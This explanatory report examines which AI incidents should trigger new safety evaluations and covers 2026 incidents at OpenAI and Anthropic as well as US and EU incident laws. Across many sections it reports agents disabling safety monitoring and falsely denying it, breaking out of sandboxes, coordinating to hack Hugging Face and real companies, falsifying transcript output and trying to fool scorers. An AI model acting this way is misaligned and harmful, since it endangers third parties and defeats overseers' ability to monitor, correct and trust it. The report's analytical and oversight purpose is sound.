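# Which AI incidents should trigger a new safety evaluation, and how to keep such evaluations from becoming routine

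## What is a post-incident evaluation?

A post-incident evaluation is a safety test of an AI model, prompted by a particular incident and designed to investigate what that incident may reveal. Most of these incidents involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, working as agents. An agent is a model with access to tools, so it can run code, use websites or send messages as well as answer questions. Developers already test frontier models before releasing them. A post-incident evaluation is an additional test, and the hard part is deciding which incidents should trigger one.

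Two events at OpenAI led to a post-incident evaluation in October 2026. On October 3, a staff member asked an agent to write test tasks based on employee feedback and told it not to send any messages about the work. The agent treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, another agent disabled the company's monitoring system while moving a program to a new setup, then denied to the user that it had done so. Neither event led to a break-in at another organisation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI is making its monitoring harder to disable and assessing whether its agents tend to evade monitoring. The first measure is a repair, while the second is a post-incident evaluation because it concerns how the agents would behave on other occasions.

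### Incidents and near misses

People who write about AI use the word "incident" in at least two ways, one of which requires harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly lead to such harm, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard".

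The other usage is based on what the agent was permitted to do. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of published incidents and evaluations, counts as an incident any publicly documented event in which an agent produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator authorized. The event may happen in ordinary use or in an internal test.

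In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI model caused harm or acted in a way its developer did not authorise, or in which someone gained unauthorised access to the model. All of these events matter for deciding when to test a model again.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. During safety testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research agency, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted a malicious software update to a real open-source project. The project's owner spotted the malicious code and rejected it, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. This looks like a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but under the wider definition it is both an incident and a near miss. The owner's vigilance prevented harm, but the model would have acted the same way up to that point if the owner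 had missed the code. That is a good reason not to make harm the only ground for a new test.

### Reporting, response, investigation and evaluation

After an incident, someone may report it, contain and repair the damage, investigate the cause, or evaluate the model again. These activities are separate, but it is easy to take one as evidence that another has happened.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper defines incident reporting as formally notifying a public authority that an event has met defined criteria. The information usually travels one way, from company to authority. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its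 effects and recovering from it, often under time pressure. In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continually exchange findings and warnings without waiting for a particular event.

A country could adopt a detailed framework for reporting AI incidents and still have no rule about when anyone must evaluate a model again. The OECD framework that Perset and colleagues describe, for example, has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, but offers no specific guidance on corrective action afterwards.

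The Forum treats root-cause analysis as a part of incident response that outside consultants may help with. It is better kept separate from the response, because a developer can close a security hole within hours and not know for months why its model exploited it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the page sends a user's private data to a stranger. Poor filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the malicious text on the page is a contextual one. The agent may also have mistaken the text for a legitimate request, which would be a cognitive error. To tell which of these mattered, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information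 about the tools the agent used.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed in July 2026 that investigators should find out what happened and also whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Logs of the original event can't show this, so someone has to create those circumstances and run the model in them, which turns the investigation into an evaluation. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* lists the access this would take, including the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

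OpenAI's procedure shows how the activities can follow different timetables. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, the ones that may lead to a "broader safety review", have no fixed deadline. That review is the closest the framework comes to evaluating a model again.

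### Four occasions for an evaluation

Evaluators may test a model at four points, and they are looking for something different at each.

| Occasion | What sets it off | What evaluators want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer plans to release a model | Whether the model is safe enough to release with its planned safeguards |
| After a change (change-triggered evaluation) | The model, its capabilities or its deployment has changed | Whether the earlier conclusions still hold |
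| On a date (periodic evaluation) | A set time has passed | Whether anything has shifted without anyone noticing |
| After an incident (post-incident evaluation) | A particular incident | What earlier tests missed, and how far the problem extends |

METR's 2026 publications include examples of most of these. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also reviewed sections of Anthropic's February and August risk reports. This is close to periodic evaluation, although reviewing a report is not the same as testing a model. On July 28, METR published its proposal for studying models after incidents.

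A change-triggered evaluation depends on somebody noticing the change. One developer promises in its safety framework to do a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such a change may undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such frameworks, marks this promise down because by the time a developer notices a jump in capability, the jump may already be larger than its safeguards can handle. This is the main argument for also testing on a fixed schedule.

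A weakness of calendar testing is that evaluators must choose what to test without a specific lead. After an incident, they know which model acted, what task it had, which tools it could use, and often what obstacle it faced. They can rebuild that situation and vary it. If they run the standard tests instead, they lose most of this advantage.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. An evaluator might give a model a program with a known security flaw and see whether the model can write code that exploits the flaw.

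A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes propensities as what models will try to do. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 tasks inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and counted how often it tried to get out. It tried in 1.5 percent of runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible without escaping, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model would try in everyday work.

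An incident often shows part of what a model can do. If a model has broken out of a sandbox, we already know it can escape that one, but not how often it would try, under which conditions, or whether it would go further. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes its propensity to escape harder to measure. If an outsider has obtained a model without its safeguards, however, a capability evaluation is needed because the urgent question is what that person could do with it.

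### Two ways to get the trigger wrong

A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires or permits an evaluation. Suppose a developer logs 1,200 incidents in one year. All but two are trivial incidents, such as an agent opening a file outside its assigned folder.

In March an agent cannot reach a test server. It finds an employee's password in a shared document, logs in with it, and deletes the log entries that recorded this. Nothing breaks. In August an agent runs a routine command that shuts down a customer's booking system for two days, costing $3 million. The agent followed its instructions exactly, but an engineer had set a permission wrongly.

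Under a narrow trigger, the developer re-evaluates a model only after an incident that costs an outside party more than $1 million. The evaluators spend a month on the August incident, which qualifies, and learn nothing new about the model. Because the March incident does not qualify, nobody finds out how often the agent hides what it did, and the next model may inherit the behavior.

Under a broad trigger, the developer evaluates again after every incident, which means more than three evaluations a day. No team can design that many new tests, so the developer automates the job by running the same set every night, and staff attach the day's incidents to the results. The March incident is handled this way too, but the standard tests include no locked server or stray password, so they miss the problem and the model passes. The developer records 1,200 post-incident evaluations, although it has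 only run a periodic evaluation every night.

A developer can err by failing to test after an incident that mattered or by testing after one that did not. An incident matters here if a well-aimed evaluation would change a conclusion about the model or a decision about its use, and people often cannot tell in advance whether it would. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating suspicious model behaviour, points out that a bad action does not establish misalignment, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The first of OpenAI's October cases might have a benign explanation, since the agent had an instruction not to send messages and may have read it too literally. The false denial in the other case is harder to explain that way. A developer that wants to catch the incidents that matter will have to accept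 some evaluations that find nothing, though a short preliminary investigation can reduce their number.

The invented figure of 1,200 is modest. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. Accounts of the report differ on where the incidents happened. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes behaviour that the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, while The Free Press Journal also mentions real-world use. The difference matters because misbehaviour in a test built to provoke it is much less surprising than the same act in ordinary work.

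Even infrequent misbehaviour can produce a large total. At a rate of 1.5 percent, a million test runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts. The total also depends heavily on who counts and what qualifies as an incident. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents.

Nobody could examine tens of thousands of incidents closely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators then worked at OpenAI's premises over six days to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that pace, one team working every day would need more than 160 years to investigate 10,000 incidents. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

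### Why the two thresholds can differ

The reporting threshold is how serious an event must be before someone has to report it. The evaluation threshold is how serious or surprising an event must be before evaluators test the model again. Lawmakers and developers can set the two at different levels because they serve different purposes. A report lets an authority know what happened, and the severity of the harm is a sensible basis for deciding whether the authority needs to know. An evaluation is worth doing if people could learn something about the model from it, and severity is a poor guide to that. In the invented example, the August shutdown should be reported but calls for hardly any new testing of the model, while evaluators should investigate the March incident even if no law requires a report.

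*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats the type of incident reported and the action that follows a report as separate dimensions of its framework.

The Frontier Model Forum wants a fairly high reporting threshold. It argues that not every near miss should require a formal report, that voluntary sharing suits these weaker signals better, and that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that the serious cases would get lost. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though the numbers above make the point about volume hard to dispute. Even if the Forum is right about reporting, a near miss, such as the malicious update from Mythos 5, could still be serious enough to justify testing a model again.

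A case from 2026 shows how the two thresholds can get mixed up. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and company officials who knew of it chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later gave two reasons: the episode did not amount to a security incident, and it resembled behaviour that the company had already reported. The first reason concerns severity, which matters for the reporting threshold but has little bearing on whether the agents needed another test. The second reason is relevant to that question, since evaluating behaviour that researchers already understand may add nothing. But if a developer believed that it had fixed the cause of the behaviour, a recurrence is a surprise and a reason to test the model again.

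## What did evaluators learn after the incidents of 2026?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done. OpenAI published its own account, and Anthropic searched its records for similar events. Both companies began this work voluntarily. How much anyone learned depended largely on whether they could run the models again.

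### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. OpenAI meant each to work alone and without internet access, and it had turned off the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents got past the controls by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. They then entered Hugging Face using login details that people had left exposed online and further flaws they found there.

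The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed it on July 16. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood its own part. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert drew OpenAI's staff to strange activity inside the company's own network. That activity had played no part in the attack, but the alert led staff to discover Hugging Face credentials on July 20, among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of these as credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its agents were probably responsible.

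About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Warnings from May onwards

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been misusing the same internal service for weeks. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

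On June 27 a security alert led on-call staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

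A trigger based on surprising behaviour would have applied by June 27 at the latest, but one based on harm would not have applied before July 11, because until then the agents had done little harm to anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI treated the July crash as a security fault and repaired it, and reported no test of why its models kept attacking the service. Such a test probably could not have changed anything in two days unless OpenAI had also delayed the restart until it had the results.

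OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. It is now writing escalation triggers based on behaviour, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It expects these triggers to lead to decisions such as pausing activity, isolating systems and approving a restart, but does not list a new evaluation of the model among them.

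### What METR proposed

According to The Decoder, METR proposed on July 28 that developers log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Logging takes little effort, and a log would have helped someone notice that agents had misused the same service in May, June and July.

METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. It also wants them to find out whether the agents deceived people, colluded with each other, or would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove that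 cause.

Investigators would need to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests also removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, later gave the US Senate written testimony, dated September 30, on the Hugging Face incident, patterns in agent risks across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

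### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on July 29, the day after METR's proposal appeared. The two sides negotiated the terms, and no incident rule triggered the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material came from the last week.

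The agreement left out much of what METR had just proposed. The investigators were not to assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were also out of scope.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that the set lacked transcripts from most of those agents. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them many more transcripts. They ended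 up with about 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning, and believed that these captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the message board that week.

The extra data changed the findings. METR and Redwood learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report based on the planned two days would have omitted this.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. METR found that the agents needed only four hours to develop a general way of cheating. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a cheat. Most of their later work went into fooling this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain output that did not come from the command shown. The investigators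 saw only small and obvious trials of this technique, though they could not rule out subtler uses.

Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined the attack. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that it was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

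Tests of one isolated agent could not have revealed this kind of behaviour, because it depended on hundreds of agents finding each other. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. It also surprised people who study these risks professionally, including Cotra, who called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### What the investigators could not check

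Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught late, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart.

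The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no sign that the analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also says the work would have been impossible in the time available without them.

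An even bigger limitation was that nobody could run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers had no access either. This was sensible containment for a model that had just attacked another company, but it kept the investigators from extending their work into a post-incident evaluation. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so it could still be tested later.

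### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of their work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. It also cut some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators made changes in response to its comments on structure, emphasis and tone.

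Critics argue that nobody can be independent on these terms. OpenAI chose the dates, limited the questions, held the data and could edit the result. Even without editing an unwelcome report, it could punish the authors by denying them access next time. It could also take credit for inviting outsiders in. Some critics want investigators with powers like those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and a law that would force companies to admit them after a severe enough incident.

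The authors concede some of this. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the data. They acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and write that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the report. They also thought that OpenAI was forthcoming and that its willingness to share more data had greatly improved the report.

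Anthropic has set terms similar to OpenAI's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication entirely, but it made no redactions.

The critics are right that OpenAI held most of the power, but the scope of the investigation seems to have mattered more than the redactions. Readers can see the marked cuts, and the authors vouch for the rest. That assurance can't make up for the questions the investigators had agreed not to answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse.

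### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers some of the causes that were off limits to the investigators, who had not seen the report beforehand and did not check its claims.

OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found that cheating, tampering with the surrounding computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

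Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI then built a new propensity evaluation, which measures how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model had the instructions and supporting software that come with OpenAI's products. This is a true post-incident evaluation, and the result is encouraging. But OpenAI reports only the ratio and not the rates themselves, so it is hard to tell how many such attacks would remain.

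The two reports divide up METR's questions roughly as follows.

| What METR's proposal asks | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Answered | Answered |
| How did the agents reason and work together? | Answered in detail | Answered in outline |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Rarely, in the material searched | Little evidence of it |
| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope | Not answered |
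| What in training produced the behaviour? | Out of scope | Partly answered |
| Would the planned fixes work? | Out of scope | Preliminary tests |

The reports also disagree in places. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information on how the scorer worked. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, although OpenAI may mean that the transcripts still show the agents setting up the false output.

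The evidence suggests that the incident was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI also describes it as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. The exact combination may well have been rare, but OpenAI's own evidence shows that several of the contributing factors increased during training, and its researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. METR and Redwood were not allowed to assess, among other things, whether there was a wider pattern.

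OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since these agents were very open in their reasoning. In October, however, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

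### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Within a day the company had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April.

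Anthropic had not known about any of these incidents, and neither had the two affected organisations it managed to reach. It began looking because of another company's incident. If its only rule had been to evaluate a model after an incident of its own, that rule would not have triggered an evaluation.

In each case Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's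 application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had checked that the fictional company's name did not match a real one, but they missed an obscure website that shared it. Models belonging to several of Irregular's customers then attacked that site, so several separate disclosures trace back to one faulty test. A developer or regulator who counts each disclosure as a new incident could order several investigations of the same mistake.

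Irregular says these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. They usually happened after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because ordinary monitoring software flags hacking, which the models were supposed to be doing. Irregular does not think the attacks on the misnamed company show much about any particular model, since the site had weak security and most frontier models could have broken in.

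Anthropic took a similar view at first. In its July post, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. It was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped.

### Running the models again

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed both the count and the interpretation of the incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet started, staff had found a set that the original search missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

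Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The interpretation changed because Anthropic did more than read the transcripts. It also restarted models partway through the original runs and edited the evidence they saw, a technique called resampling. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it had not attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run without the preceding context, and they were much more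 likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Resampling also weakened the most hopeful finding from July. When Anthropic restarted the research model that had stopped its attack, the model usually continued, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better than before, because it was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised.

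Anthropic now thinks that its models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both before. It also admits that in July it relied on what Claude wrote to make claims about what Claude believed, and that it should not have made them so strongly.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The figure was about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the original review, incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. They were rare partly because very few runs combined an open connection with a task that the model could not finish inside the simulation. Repeating the original tests would mostly have confirmed that harmful behaviour was rare, without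 showing how common it was under those conditions.

Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the figures from the simulations. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation, and this time they were right. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how these models would act on the real internet.

Earlier testing missed the problem because Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic has now added one to its pre-release tests. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic looked for a cause in training but could not identify a single source, and biased reasoning had generally declined from one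 production model to the next.

Anthropic's post-incident evaluation was stronger than any done on OpenAI's research model, mainly because Anthropic could still run the models involved. Its drawback is that Anthropic was assessing itself.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has agreed to investigate the same four incidents. The terms look broader than those at OpenAI, because Anthropic promises access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows its employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

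Eight weeks from Anthropic's announcement would have ended in early November. By late November, METR had not listed any report on the incidents among its publications. The study of Anthropic that METR published on November 5, after an 11-week investigation, is about the company's use of AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the work on the hacking incidents.

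Anthropic also has a fifth case to examine, the malicious update that Mythos 5 submitted during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so a misconfigured connection cannot account for this case.

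## How do AI laws and bills define a serious incident?

OpenAI chose to disclose its part in the Hugging Face break-in. California already required developers to report serious incidents, but state officials concluded that the law did not apply to this one. Other laws and bills would treat the same event differently, often because of small differences in wording. All of them set thresholds for reporting, but these thresholds also matter for deciding when to evaluate a model again, because a regulator cannot ask for a test after an incident it never hears about.

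### Which rules are already law?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026. California has since adopted two more AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, but these concern independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

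New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is also law. Legislators replaced its original text with one that closely follows California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state legislature's online code. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, defines a reportable incident in the same way.

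The EU AI Act is law, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may choose to sign, describes how to meet those duties. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena still expected enforcement to come later.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but three bills before Congress define an AI incident. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial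 Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill, developers would have a single US definition to follow for these risks.

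### What counts as an incident?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
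3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

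Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would learn little new from a law limited to mass harm.

The EU's definition also depends on harm, so a near miss does not qualify. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure or involvement directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

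Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access to systems, even if the attempts fail and cause no harm. It would also cover near misses that only luck or someone outside the developer kept from posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. The malicious update that Mythos 5 submitted to an open-source project may well count as a near miss, because the project's owner stopped it and Anthropic's safeguards did not.

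Moran's bill goes further and treats some capabilities as reportable by themselves. In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, according to Fortune (2026). Under this bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report that finding even if Astra had never attacked anyone. Such a report may be useful to a government, but it would make a poor trigger for a post-incident evaluation. Developers usually discover a capability by evaluating the model, so requiring an evaluation after every report of this kind could make them repeat the test they had just finished.

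Warner's bill has the broadest definition and the lightest duties. It defines an AI safety incident as any event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system's operation will endanger life, health, property or the environment. A separate category covers security incidents, such as an event that makes an AI system easier to manipulate. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish examples of material increases in risk. Companies, public bodies and researchers could voluntarily report incidents to NIST.

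The main differences are as follows.

| Element | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done or risked | Harm, except for deception | Harm | Risk can be enough | Risk can be enough | Risk is enough |
| Link to the model | Varies by category | Direct or indirect | Varies by category | Behaviour or capability of the model, or access to its weights | Event raises the risk from an AI system |
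| Internal use | Included | Doubtful before release | Included | Included | No exemption |
| Conduct in tests | Exempts deception that the test was designed to elicit | No specific exemption | Same as SB 53 | Narrower exemption | No exemption |
| When the clock starts | California: discovery. New York: determination or reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement | Reasonable belief | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Not applicable |
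| Deadline | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days | None |
| Recipient | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce | NIST |

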